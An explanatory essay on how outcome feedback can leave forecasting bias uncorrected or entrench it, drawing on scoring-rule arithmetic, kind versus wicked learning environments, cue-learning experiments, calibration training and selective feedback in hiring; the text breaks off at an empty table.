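# Why outcome feedback can entrench forecasting bias instead of correcting it

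## What an outcome can and cannot teach a forecaster

A forecast is a statement about something the forecaster does not yet know. It can be a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, or a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Outcome feedback is what the forecaster learns afterwards, such as that inflation was 3% or that it rained. It does not include an explanation of why the forecast was right or wrong. Weather services, employers, airlines and the engineers who train forecasting software all depend on it. Forecasters who see many outcomes often keep the errors they started with, and sometimes become more confident in them, although most people assume that enough feedback will remove those errors.

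Some forecasting error is systematic bias, which runs in the same direction across many forecasts, so averaging does not remove it. For example, Niu and Harvey (2022) report in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* that people surveyed about inflation expect it to be higher than it turns out to be. The rest of the error is noise, the variation that no available information predicts. Noise averages out over many forecasts, but it can account for nearly all of a single result.

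The usual check for bias in probability forecasts is calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance should happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who claims to be 80% sure but is right 70% of the time is overconfident. This check requires many forecasts, because a 70% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. Calibration also doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones, a separate skill that researchers call resolution or discrimination. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

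In theory, outcome feedback gives a forecaster reason to expect to be calibrated, but it does not guarantee that they will be. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) considers a forecaster whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory. If this forecaster knows how every earlier event turned out before making each new forecast, they always expect to be calibrated. Without feedback, the forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as all independent of one another. But a forecaster with a misspecified model, one that leaves out the truth, can meet every condition of the argument, expect to be calibrated, and be wrong.

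### Failure to correct, entrenchment and amplification

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to events that happen 70% of the time, and then sees how 100 of those forecasts turn out. If the feedback works, the forecaster's estimates for such events move down towards 70%. If the forecaster keeps saying 80% and trusts their own judgment as much as before, the feedback has failed to correct the bias. If they keep saying 80% but trust their judgment more, so that it would take a longer run of misses to change their mind, the feedback has entrenched the bias. If they start saying 90%, the feedback has amplified it.

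Amplification and entrenchment are easy to confuse, partly because "confidence" can mean either the probability a forecaster puts on an event or the forecaster's trust in their way of arriving at probabilities. Amplification changes the stated forecasts, while entrenchment changes the trust, which a record of forecasts alone will not reveal. A researcher who finds that a bias is the same size before and after feedback cannot tell whether people ignored the outcomes or took them as confirmation that they were right. To find out, the researcher has to ask people how accurate they think they are, or see how readily they revise. A bias can also shrink a little while the forecaster's trust grows a lot.

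Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, argue that experience can give people false beliefs and that their later actions can then reinforce the bias. On this account, acting on a mistaken belief changes the evidence people see next. Feedback can also amplify bias in simpler ways, the simplest of which arises because a single outcome contains little information.

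### What one result is worth

The standard measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Let the true probability of an event be p and let the forecaster report r. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the score is r². The expected score is therefore

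p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is noise, which no forecaster can eliminate. The term (r − p)² is the loss added by the bias. For the forecaster who says 80% when the truth is 70%, the expected loss is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A ten-point bias, which most people would consider serious, accounts for less than a twentieth of that loss.

Individual results are misleading here because most of them favour the biased forecaster. Suppose one person gives an event an 80% chance and another correctly gives it 70%. If the event happens, the overconfident forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the accurate one 0.09, where lower is better. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.64 and 0.49. The overconfident forecaster therefore wins seven times in ten on average. The accurate one does better in the long run only because the overconfident forecaster loses by 0.15 and wins by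 just 0.05. Judging a method by its latest result will usually encourage a forecaster to exaggerate.

Even careful reasoning about a single result teaches a forecaster little. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time or only 70% of the time. One hit should raise their confidence in the 80% figure from 50% to 53%, and one miss should lower it to 40%.

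Niu and Harvey quote a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues that gives much the same explanation. The review found that studies tended to show outcome feedback to be the least effective form of feedback. Lawrence and colleagues suggested that the latest outcome contains noise, so forecasters struggle to separate error due to their own judgment from error due to chance. Todd and Hammond had raised a different difficulty in 1965. A forecaster who learns that their prediction of a student's exam grade was too high still does not know what to change, because the outcome does not show whether, for example, they gave too much weight to past grades or too little to absences.

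### How many results it takes

If single results are so weak, how many does a forecaster need? Suppose the forecaster keeps a record of n events, all given 80%, and counts how many happened. The observed frequency varies by chance around the true one, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A bias of size b stands two standard errors clear of chance, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, when b = 2√(p(1 − p)/n). Rearranging gives

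n = 4p(1 − p)/b².

For p = 0.7, detecting a ten-point bias takes n = 4 × 0.21/0.01 = 84 forecasts. For p = 0.75, detecting a five-point bias takes n = 4 × 0.1875/0.0025 = 300 forecasts. Someone who makes one such forecast a month would need seven years to detect the ten-point bias and twenty-five years to detect the five-point one.

These figures somewhat understate how many results a forecaster needs. With 84 results, the gap equals two standard errors on average, so the observed gap will be smaller than that about half the time. To reach two standard errors about five times in six, the forecaster needs 189 results for the ten-point bias and 675 for the five-point one. The calculation also assumes that there is a written record and that the outcomes are independent. Twenty forecasts that depend on the same election contain far less information than twenty about separate matters. Bias is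 also harder to detect from average scores than from frequencies. It takes about 336 forecasts for the difference in mean Brier score between the 80% forecaster and the 70% forecaster to reach two standard errors.

### Proper scoring rules

A badly chosen score can add a bias of its own. Suppose an employer scores forecasters by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a loss of 0.42 by saying 70%, but only 0.30 by saying 100%. Under this rule, forecasters who respond to their scores will learn to overstate their confidence, and their forecasts will get worse the more diligently they respond.

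A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r. The expected Brier score is (r − p)² plus a term that doesn't depend on r, so it is lowest, and therefore best, when r = p. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, and higher scores are better. Its expected value is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which is highest at r = p, the only point where its slope with respect to r, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero.

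The Brier and log scores differ most for extreme forecasts. If a forecaster says 99% and the event does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The log score is −4.6, and at a stated 100% it would have been minus infinity. For moderate biases the two rules give similar results. In the running example the expected log score is −0.611 for the accurate forecaster and −0.639 for the overconfident one, so the bias again accounts for less than a twentieth of the total. Switching from one proper rule to the other does not make the bias easy to distinguish from noise.

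A proper scoring rule removes any motive to misreport a belief, but it doesn't correct a mistaken one. A forecaster who sincerely believes that each of a set of events has an 80% chance will report 80% and expect an average Brier score of 0.16. If the events actually happen 70% of the time, the average will be 0.22.

### Kind and wicked environments

All the arithmetic so far assumes that the forecaster learns every outcome and that the events in the record resemble those still to be forecast. These assumptions hold in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), called kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, but not in wicked ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. His example of a wicked environment was the practice of an early twentieth-century New York physician known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. The physician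 examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions always came true because he was carrying the disease from one mouth to the next on his hands.

The physician's predictions were all correct, so each new case gave him more reason to trust a worthless test, and no scoring rule would have revealed the error.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, define the distinction more exactly. They separate the setting where a person learns, L, from the target setting where the person uses what they learned, T. An environment is kind when the information in the two settings matches closely and wicked when it does not. They list six cases and illustrate each with a personnel manager predicting how well job applicants will perform.

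| Case | Relation of L to T | The manager's situation |
|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | Identical | Test scores predict performance perfectly |
| B (kind) | The same apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| C (wicked) | L is only a part of T | Low scorers never got the job, so nobody knows how they would have done |
| D (wicked) | T is only a part of L | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager has not noticed |
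| E (wicked) | Partial overlap, for systematic reasons | The people hired get excellent mentors, which lifts their performance |
| F (wicked) | Nothing in common | The manager goes by looks, which have no bearing on performance |

Case C is selective feedback, where the forecaster sees outcomes for only some cases, usually those they chose to act on. The typhoid physician belongs under Case E because his own actions produced the outcomes he learned from.

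Noise alone does not make an environment wicked on this scheme, even though Hogarth and colleagues point out that people can predict worse in a very noisy Case B than in Case C. The two cases differ in the effect of more data. In Case B, some finite number of results will be enough, whether that is 84 or 300. In the wicked cases, Hogarth and colleagues say only that larger samples "might not help", but larger samples can also entrench the error. As results accumulate, the standard error shrinks around the wrong number, and a forecaster who assumes that L matches T becomes more certain of that number with each result. This can happen through ordinary statistical reasoning applied to the wrong sample, without any vanity or stubbornness.

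People tend to assume the match, which Hogarth and colleagues describe as a default strategy. They consider it fairly excusable because it is simple, it is often good enough when a decision needs only a rough direction, and it is unclear even in principle how someone should correct for observations they never made.

### Can anyone apply the labels in advance?

Once a forecaster has failed, it is easy to find a mismatch and call the environment wicked. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) is an example. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, discusses a question from Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl. Dyatlov asked the International Atomic Energy Agency how the operators should have compensated for design errors they did not know about. Brooker concludes that Chernobyl was a wicked environment for its operators. That is probably correct, but it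 is easy to conclude after a reactor has exploded and investigators have explained why. The conclusion would have been useful the week before, when the operators' experience must have seemed to them a sound guide.

The framework can explain any failure. If an environment is kind, Hogarth and colleagues write, then any errors "must be attributed to the person". If it is wicked, errors can be blamed on the task. They also allow that kindness comes in degrees and that different reference classes, meaning the groups of cases an inference is about, can imply different inferences. A changing environment is probably wicked on their account, unless people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. The border between kind and wicked is also unclear. A test that predicts performance very weakly falls under Case B and is kind, but a test that predicts nothing looks like Case F.

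The remedy is to settle the label before the forecasts resolve, using facts other than the forecaster's accuracy. A list of questions in Hogarth's 2001 book, reproduced in Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, covers most of the facts needed. How many times have you made this kind of judgment? Was the feedback clear? How soon did it arrive? Could self-fulfilling prophecies or other actions have compromised it? How large a part did luck play?

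A researcher could turn these into measurements: the share of forecasts whose outcomes become known, whether that share depends on what the forecast was, how long the outcomes take, and how far new cases differ from old ones. To learn whether forecasts influence outcomes, they could withhold some forecasts at random from the people who act on them. Labeling an environment kind would then predict that a bias shrinks as results accumulate, at roughly the pace the sample-size formula allows, while labeling it wicked would predict that the bias levels off well short of zero.

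Changing one feature of the environment and checking whether judgments improve would be a better test still. Hogarth counted the hospital emergency room as a classic wicked environment because its staff rarely learn how patients fare after leaving. Commoncog reads Hogarth as classifying how a person learned, not the field they work in, so medicine can be kind in some settings and wicked in others. It suggests forwarding patients' outcomes to the doctors. If emergency doctors received every outcome and their judgments got no better, that would cast serious doubt on the diagnosis of wickedness.

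In experiments from 2011, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch simulated outcomes one after another for probability problems that people typically get wrong. Participants gave quite accurate answers and were confident in them. These encouraging results show that people can learn from outcomes when the setting they learn in matches the one they must judge. But a simulation creates that match by design, so the results don't help anyone recognise a match outside a simulation.

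### Why rain forecasters do well

Hogarth's example of a kind environment, quoted by Didau (2015) in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, was the meteorologist, who receives accurate and timely feedback on her forecasts. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported results from operational and experimental programmes in the United States in which forecasters used their own judgment to assign probabilities to rain and to the day's highest and lowest temperatures. They found that forecasters could do this reliably, the meteorologists' term for being calibrated. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1981) surveyed the research literature in *Calibration of Probabilities* and called weather forecasters "quite well calibrated", adding that they typically had several years of practice in assessing probabilities.

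Much of the credit belongs to the task. American forecasters have issued rain probabilities nationwide since 1965. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) gives the definition of the event as at least a hundredth of an inch of rain, generally at the official gauge, so nobody can argue afterwards about whether it rained. Forecasters learn the outcome within a day or so, while they still remember their reasoning. They learn it whether they forecast 10% or 90%, so the feedback is not selective. The forecast has no effect on the rain. Next week's weather comes from much the same climate as last week's, with seasonal changes that anyone can learn.

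Weather forecasters also get many outcomes to learn from. Suppose a forecaster makes two rain forecasts on each of 220 shifts a year, spread evenly over the eleven levels from 0% to 100%. Each level then gets 40 results a year, so collecting the 84 needed to expose a ten-point bias at any one level takes a little over two years. The National Weather Service scored the forecasts, so forecasters did not have to rely on memory. Cooley, Zbar and colleagues, in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978*, reported gradual improvement in both temperature and precipitation forecasts over those five years.

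Feedback may not explain all of that improvement. Computer guidance was advancing in the same period, and from 1972 it included a statistical estimate of the chance of rain, which forecasters could consult before making their own. Some of their calibration may have come from that estimate. The weather service had no comparison group of forecasters who never found out whether it rained, and it probably could not have had one. Researchers can create such a group in a laboratory by withholding outcomes from some participants but not others.

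## Laboratory experiments on learning from noisy outcomes

Most laboratory research on learning from noisy outcomes uses a procedure called multiple-cue probability learning. On each trial, a participant sees a few pieces of information, called cues, uses them to predict something unknown, and then sees the right answer. The cues predict the answer imperfectly, so even someone who uses them as well as possible will sometimes be wrong.

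*The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972) tested 972 students on a simple prediction task. On each of 300 trials, a student saw a square or a triangle drawn in vertical or horizontal bars and had three seconds to predict whether a left or a right arrow would come next. The arrow then appeared for two seconds. Castellan told the students that it was "virtually impossible" to be right every time, but that how well they did would depend on how much they learned. In one of the task's two versions, one feature of the figure had a correlation of about 0.6 with the arrow and the other had almost none.

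In Hogarth's scheme, this is a kind environment (Case B). Students see every outcome immediately, their predictions don't affect the arrow, and the same process generates every trial. If people fail to learn here, selective feedback and self-fulfilling predictions can't be the reason.

### Knowledge and consistency

A participant may do badly because they don't know how the cues relate to the answer. They may also know it perfectly well and fail to apply it in the same way each time. The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates these two failings. Rose (1974), in *The Impact of Evaluative Feedback on Learning and Performance*, sets out the standard version. The researcher fits one linear equation that predicts the true answers from the cues, and another that predicts the participant's judgments from the same cues. Four correlations then describe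 the participant's performance:

- Achievement, r_a, is the correlation between the judgments and the true answers.
- Task predictability, R_e, is the correlation between the true answers and the predictions of the first equation.
- Consistency, R_s, is the correlation between the judgments and the predictions of the second equation.
- Knowledge, G, is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations.

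In 1964 Tucker showed that these quantities fit together as follows:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²)).

Here C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It reflects any pattern that the participant uses but a linear equation misses. When there is no such pattern, achievement is G × R_e × R_s. Participants then cannot do better than the task's predictability allows, and they do worse when they lack knowledge, consistency or both.

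People can learn from noisy outcomes, and participants in some experiments come close to the best possible achievement. Holzworth (1999), in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, summarises a 1965 experiment in which Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues. The best possible achievement was 0.83, and the participants reached about 0.73. Their consistency was about 0.90, and their judgments correlated at about 0.85 with the ideal ones, which implies a knowledge score of roughly 0.85/0.90 = 0.94. Inconsistency therefore lowered their achievement more than gaps in their knowledge did. In another experiment, the same researchers showed 29 nurses the right answer after every prediction, and within 20 trials the nurses were weighting three cues in the right order of importance.

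### Outcomes that made people worse

In 1973 Hammond, Summers and Deane published *Negative effects of outcome-feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*. They gave 30 undergraduates a probabilistic task. Some students saw the correct answer after every trial, some received information about the properties of the task, and some received both. Students who received both did worse than students who received only the task information. Holzworth summarized outcome feedback as "not only unnecessary for improved performance but impeded performance as well".

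An experiment with thirty students across three conditions is too small to justify much confidence on its own. But a larger one suggests that outcomes do harm by making people's judgments less consistent. Schmitt, Coyle and Saari tested 160 university students in 1977, with and without outcomes and with various kinds of task information. Holzworth reports that the students who saw outcomes weighted the cues slightly more accurately (a higher G in the lens model) but applied their weights less consistently (a lower R_s).

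Howson's doctoral research, also from 1977, comes closer to showing entrenchment. In Holzworth's account, Howson gave every participant complete instructions about the task, yet those who then saw noisy outcomes did worse than those who saw none. A third group did better than both after receiving what Howson called calculated feedback, presumably the rule's answer without the noise. Howson then switched some participants between conditions. People who began seeing noisy outcomes after receiving no feedback performed worse but thought they were improving. When Howson took feedback away, people improved but thought they were getting worse. The noisy outcomes therefore made these participants less accurate and more trusting of their own judgment, although Howson measured overall accuracy and not error in a particular direction.

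Feedback does harm fairly often in other settings too. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 effect sizes and found that feedback improved performance by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Their analysis covers many kinds of feedback besides outcomes in prediction tasks, so we can't use it to estimate how often noisy outcomes do harm, but it does make the result of Hammond and colleagues seem less likely to be a fluke.

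### Chasing noise

The best-known explanation comes from psychologist Berndt Brehmer's 1980 paper *In one word: Not from experience*. Brehmer argued that people approach a prediction task looking for a rule that always works. They draw candidate rules from memory and use the outcomes only to test them. But in a noisy task, even the correct rule eventually fails. Someone who expects a perfect rule takes this failure as proof that the rule is wrong and switches to another, which is probably worse.

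*The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) cites a suggestion by Arkes and colleagues that outcome feedback makes people more likely to switch hypotheses after an error, even when they abandon the best available hypothesis. In Alm and Brehmer's 1980 experiments with 64 undergraduates, many participants never worked out that a random task was random.

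Brehmer also says that people seek confirming evidence and disregard negative information, which seems to conflict with the claim that they drop rules too readily. A theory that allows people both to drop rules too readily and to keep them too long could explain almost any result. The two claims are compatible if people switch freely between particular rules but keep assuming that some perfect rule exists, though that explanation needs its own test.

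A simple calculation shows how chasing noise can hurt a forecaster who already knows the right rule. Suppose this forecaster starts each forecast from the rule, then adds a fraction k of the amount by which the last outcome differed from what the rule predicted. Measure outcomes on a scale where their variance is 1. The rule then accounts for R_e² of the variance and noise for 1 − R_e². If trials are independent, the last miss has nothing to do with the next outcome, so it only adds variance to the forecasts. Consistency becomes

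R_s = R_e / √(R_e² + k²(1 − R_e²)),

and achievement is R_e × R_s, because knowledge is still perfect (G = 1).

| Share of the last miss carried over (k) | Achievement when R_e = 0.8 | Achievement when R_e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Full chasing lowers this forecaster's achievement by a fifth in the more predictable task and by two fifths in the noisier one. The forecaster would do better to ignore the outcomes altogether.

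Brehmer showed in 1978 that real participants are less consistent when the task is noisier. But the same experiments are evidence against chasing as the full explanation. Brehmer trained people on one part of a cue's range and tested them on another part, for which they had no earlier outcomes to recall. They were just as inconsistent on the untrained part. According to Holzworth's summary, Brehmer concluded that inconsistency reflects a general unreliability in people's responses, which grows as the task becomes less predictable.

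In 1978, Brehmer and Kuylenstierna tested whether a warning about noise helps people learn, in four experiments with 132 students. Telling people that the task was probabilistic did not get them to adopt statistical strategies, and telling them to use such strategies did not improve their performance. This suggests that expecting a perfect rule is not the whole problem. Further experiments in 1980 gave the same result. The researchers concluded that people lack the mental capacity to carry out a statistical strategy. This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, since people might also fail because nobody has shown them how. But Lindberg and Brehmer reported something similar in 1977, when they gave participants full information and let them choose which outcomes to see. According to Holzworth, the participants used the best rules but did not apply them with full consistency.

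### Telling people how the cues work

Task information did help in many of these experiments. This means telling people how strongly each cue relates to the answer, or what form the relation takes. In 1989 Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the research on what psychologists call cognitive feedback, which they divided into information about the task, about the person's own use of the cues, and about how well the two correspond. They thought that task information was responsible for the improvements.

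Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested this by asking 133 undergraduates to predict how many games major league baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one of four combinations of feedback or none, and repeated the task. Every group that received task information did better than the group that received no feedback. Students who learned only how they had been using the cues did no better than the no-feedback group, and adding this to task information brought no further gain. Students' ratings of how helpful and understandable the feedback was did not differ between groups, so they were apparently poor judges of which feedback helped them.

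An experimenter who designs a task already knows how the cues relate to the outcome, but outside the laboratory someone must estimate this task information from many past outcomes. The success of task information therefore suggests that people are bad at combining outcomes one at a time in their heads, rather than that outcomes are uninformative. It also suggests that a statistician with a complete record can combine the outcomes for them.

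Extra information doesn't always help either. Castellan gave students messages every 10 or 20 trials about how useful each cue was, how much they relied on it, or what percentage of their predictions had been right. None of these messages raised the share of correct predictions above what students achieved from outcomes alone. This was puzzling for some years because similar information usually did help when cues and answers were quantities on a scale.

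*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (Weston, Newell and colleagues, 2009) reports three experiments with cues that were either present or absent. Feedback could be effective if it helped participants work out the direction of each cue, meaning whether the cue made the event more or less likely. Participants seemed to use the directions in a simple additive strategy, even though the true relation was more complicated. A number for a cue's usefulness alone doesn't show its direction, and with cues like Castellan's square and triangle, participants have no natural way to guess which shape goes with which arrow.

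What people already know also affects how well they learn from outcomes. In a 1981 study of 60 undergraduates, Adelman compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback and varied whether the labels on the cues suggested how the task worked. When the labels gave no hint, students did better with cognitive feedback, even if the cues predicted the answer perfectly. When the labels pointed in the right direction, students did just as well with outcome feedback, according to Holzworth. Outcome feedback therefore seems to work better for adjusting a roughly correct idea than for finding one from scratch, which suggests that it helps forecasters with sound background knowledge more than those whose starting assumptions are wrong.

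### Training people to be less sure

All these experiments concern the accuracy of predictions, but confidence does not simply follow accuracy. In experiments Armelius published in 1979, people's confidence depended on how well they believed they were doing, not on their actual performance.

Calibration feedback shows people how closely their confidence has matched their accuracy over many forecasts. In 1980 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people judge between three and eleven sets of 200 items. After each set, they went over measures of overconfidence and calibration graphs with each participant in detail. According to Sieck and Arkes, calibration improved after a single set and its review, and further sets added little.

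Sieck and Arkes tested both outcome feedback and calibration feedback on a more realistic task. Participants played lawyers assessing potential jurors, who were respondents to an American social survey. They saw each juror's age, party affiliation, drinking, attendance at religious services and opinion of premarital sex. They then guessed whether the juror would allow a terminally ill patient to end their own life, and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that the guess was right.

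In the first experiment 114 students judged 120 jurors and then took a test on 60 more. About half of them learned the true answer after each of the first 120 judgments. Some could also click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, which had been right 77% of the time for the people used to build it. These are the test results for students who had no access to the equation:

| | No outcomes | Outcomes after each of 120 judgments |
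|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 76% | 75% |
| Correct | 61% | 62% |
| Overconfidence | 15 points | 13 points |

The small differences could easily be due to chance. Both groups' Brier scores, 0.265 and 0.258, were worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. The students had seen 120 outcomes, which was enough to detect a 13-point gap, since the sample-size formula given earlier puts the number needed at about 56.

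One result from this experiment counts against entrenchment. After the test, Sieck and Arkes asked the students with access to the equation how often they had been right when they disagreed with it. Students who had seen outcomes said 49%, which was 24 points too high, and the others said 61%, which was 37 points too high. Outcomes seem to have lowered the students' general opinion of their own judgment without changing their confidence about each new juror, so the feedback neither corrected the bias nor made them more confident.

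In the second experiment, all 148 paid participants saw outcomes, and some also received calibration feedback, a bar chart comparing their average confidence with their percentage correct. Those who received the chart had to say whether it showed overconfidence. On the later test they were overconfident by 6 points, against 7 or 8 for people who had not seen the chart, which was not a significant difference. Sieck and Arkes suspected that some participants had dismissed the chart as the result of an unusually tricky batch of jurors, while others had ignored it.

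The third experiment made the chart harder to ignore. Participants had to enter their average confidence and percentage correct from memory, then say in which direction they should adjust their confidence and by how much. The computer would not let them continue until they got these answers right. This time overconfidence on the test was 6 points, compared with 10 in the control group.

People usually cite the paper for this success, but the enhanced feedback reduced overconfidence indirectly. Average confidence was 74% in both groups. The participants who had worked through the chart were less overconfident because they were more accurate (68% compared with 64%), and they were more accurate because they consulted the equation, which forecast better than they did, on 68% of trials instead of 48%. Sieck and Arkes also ran a small check without the equation, in which the feedback lowered average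 confidence from 74.6% to 71.1% but accuracy stayed below 58% in both groups. So people who had just worked out exactly how overconfident they were remained overconfident by more than 13 points. The drop in confidence was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction.

Outcome feedback had better results with stock price forecasts. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, Önkal and Muradoǧlu gave forecasters either simple outcomes, outcomes in the same format as the forecasts, or an overall accuracy score with detailed calibration information. Calibration improved in every group, but simple outcomes did not improve forecasters' skill, which is distinct from calibration. It is unclear why outcomes helped calibration here but not with jurors. Seeing an outcome beside a probability forecast may provide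 some of the same information as a calibration chart, but this would not explain the improvement in the group that saw only simple outcomes.

### Predicting one's own memory

Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf (2026), in *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, tested how well people learn about themselves. They used judgments of learning (JOLs), which are predictions of whether one will remember something later. In their first experiment, 156 students at the University of Mannheim studied three lists of 40 German nouns. After seeing each word, the students estimated their chance of recalling it, and after each list they wrote down all the words they could remember.

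The researchers used two cues that people are known to misjudge. Half the words were in large type, which makes them seem more memorable but has little or no effect on recall. Half would appear a second time before the test, which improves recall a great deal, though people barely allow for this in their predictions. After each list, one group saw which words they had and had not recalled, sorted by type size and number of presentations. Another group saw the same feedback with their own prediction beside each word. A third saw average results from earlier participants, with a note that many students overestimate the effect of type size and underestimate the effect of repetition. The control group spent the time typing the names of mountains, capitals or rivers.

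None of the feedback improved people's use of the cues. Over the whole experiment, after setting other effects aside, the second presentation accounted for 86% of the variance in recall but only 3% of the variance in predictions. Type size accounted for 4% of the variance in recall and 33% of the variance in predictions. People relied less on type size with each list, but the decline was just as large among those who typed the names of rivers.

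The overall level of the predictions was much easier to change. On the first list, predictions exceeded recall by about 5 percentage points. On the later lists they fell about 3 points short, and again feedback made no difference. Someone who looked only at average overconfidence would conclude that these students had learned from experience, but they were still predicting from the wrong cues.

Navarro-Báez and colleagues then gave 40 people all of this feedback at once, in an experiment that replaced repetition with another irrelevant cue, words in aLtErNaTiNg letters, but the feedback did not help. In a third experiment they added a written explanation of the illusions, including the feeling that words in large type are easier to learn, and people allowed somewhat better for repetition. A fourth experiment repeated the treatment and did not find this improvement, so the third result does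 not deserve much weight.

Task information helped the students who were predicting baseball results but failed here. Navarro-Báez and colleagues suggest that people prefer their own experience to a warning because they regard themselves as experts on their own minds. Words in large type also continue to feel easy each time they appear, regardless of earlier feedback, whereas a table of baseball statistics doesn't produce a new illusion on every trial.

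### From students to experienced forecasters

These experiments had comparison groups, which the weather service lacked. They also had a kind environment, in which forecasters received prompt and complete outcomes. A 13-point bias still remained after 120 outcomes, so forecasters' difficulty in using the outcomes must explain much of the bias.

It is much less clear that the same people would still be 13 points overconfident after ten years. Most of these experiments lasted a session or two, and participants had little reason to care about squares, arrows or imaginary law firms. Participants in the second juror experiment were overconfident even though they were paid, but ten dollars for attending is a much weaker incentive than a professional reputation. Longer experience also seems to help. Sieck and Arkes describe an experiment in which Dougherty showed people either 80 or 240 fictitious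 patients with their diagnoses. Those who saw more patients diagnosed new ones more accurately but were no more confident, so they were better calibrated. Sieck and Arkes also describe a 1987 study in which Keren asked bridge players to estimate their chances of making their contracts. Expert players were extremely well calibrated, while less experienced players were overconfident. Keren credited practice with regular outcomes, but the players were not randomly assigned to become experts, and overconfident players may have quit because they lost too often.

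Expertise can also make people less willing to use accurate rules. In 1986, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which of three baseball players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 seasons. They told everyone that choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time. According to Sieck and Arkes, participants who knew more about baseball were more confident, used the rule less and got fewer answers right. Similarly, once doctors in one emergency room could choose whether to use an accurate formula for diagnosing a type of heart disease, they applied it to 2.8% of patients.

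Like the typhoid physician, some working forecasters also influence the outcomes they predict, a problem the standard task removes. In a 1981 dissertation, Camerer studied this problem in the laboratory by making outcomes depend on the participants' judgments instead of the cues. Holzworth reports that the participants became overconfident.

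## Hiring decisions where only the accepted are observed

In most laboratory tasks, participants see an outcome after every prediction, but a hiring manager sees outcomes only for the applicants who got the job. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Einhorn and Hogarth used decisions of this kind to explain why people remained very confident in their judgment even though researchers had repeatedly found that experts and non-experts judged poorly, and that in some clinical settings their predictions had no validity. Einhorn and Hogarth argued that experience can maintain this confidence because poor judgment often leads to good results.

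### The empty cells

Every applicant belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether the manager accepts or rejects them and whether they would succeed or fail in the job. Finding out whether the manager has any skill requires comparing the success rate of the accepted applicants with the rate the rejected ones would have achieved. But the rejected applicants never do the job, so their two cells stay empty.

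Suppose 100 people apply and 60 of them would succeed. A manager with no skill, who might as well draw names from a hat, accepts 30. On average the four cells contain these numbers:

| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 18 | 12 |
| Rejected | 42 | 28 |

The success rate is 60% in both rows, so the manager has no skill at picking good applicants. The manager sees only the top row and never learns about the 42 good applicants in the bottom row.

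Now suppose the firm trains its new employees, which raises their success rate to 80%. The manager sees 24 of the 30 succeed, despite having chosen no better than before. If the firm had hired and trained the other 70 applicants, 56 of them (also 80%) would have succeeded. Acting on a forecast helps to make it come true, which Einhorn and Hogarth called a treatment effect when they restated their analysis in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), a review of research on judgment and choice.

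A manager who reasons carefully can still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a manager initially thinks they are equally likely to have skill at hiring or to have none. They expect 80% of their hires to succeed if they have skill and 60% if they don't. After 24 of 30 hires succeed, the manager applies Bayes' rule and becomes 94% sure of having skill. A second year with the same results raises that to 99.6%. But the manager's model is misspecified because it leaves out the training, so each year's results entrench the mistake.

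Besides training, the base rate and the acceptance rate can also create false success. A manager with no skill will have a hit rate that matches the base rate, the share of all applicants who would succeed, whatever the acceptance rate. A manager with a little skill can look much better by accepting a smaller share of applicants. The next table leaves out training and assumes that the modestly skilled manager's judgments correlate at 0.3 with applicants' later performance and that both follow a normal distribution.

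| Applicants who would succeed | Hit rate with no skill | Modest skill, accepts 70% | Modest skill, accepts 30% | Modest skill, accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
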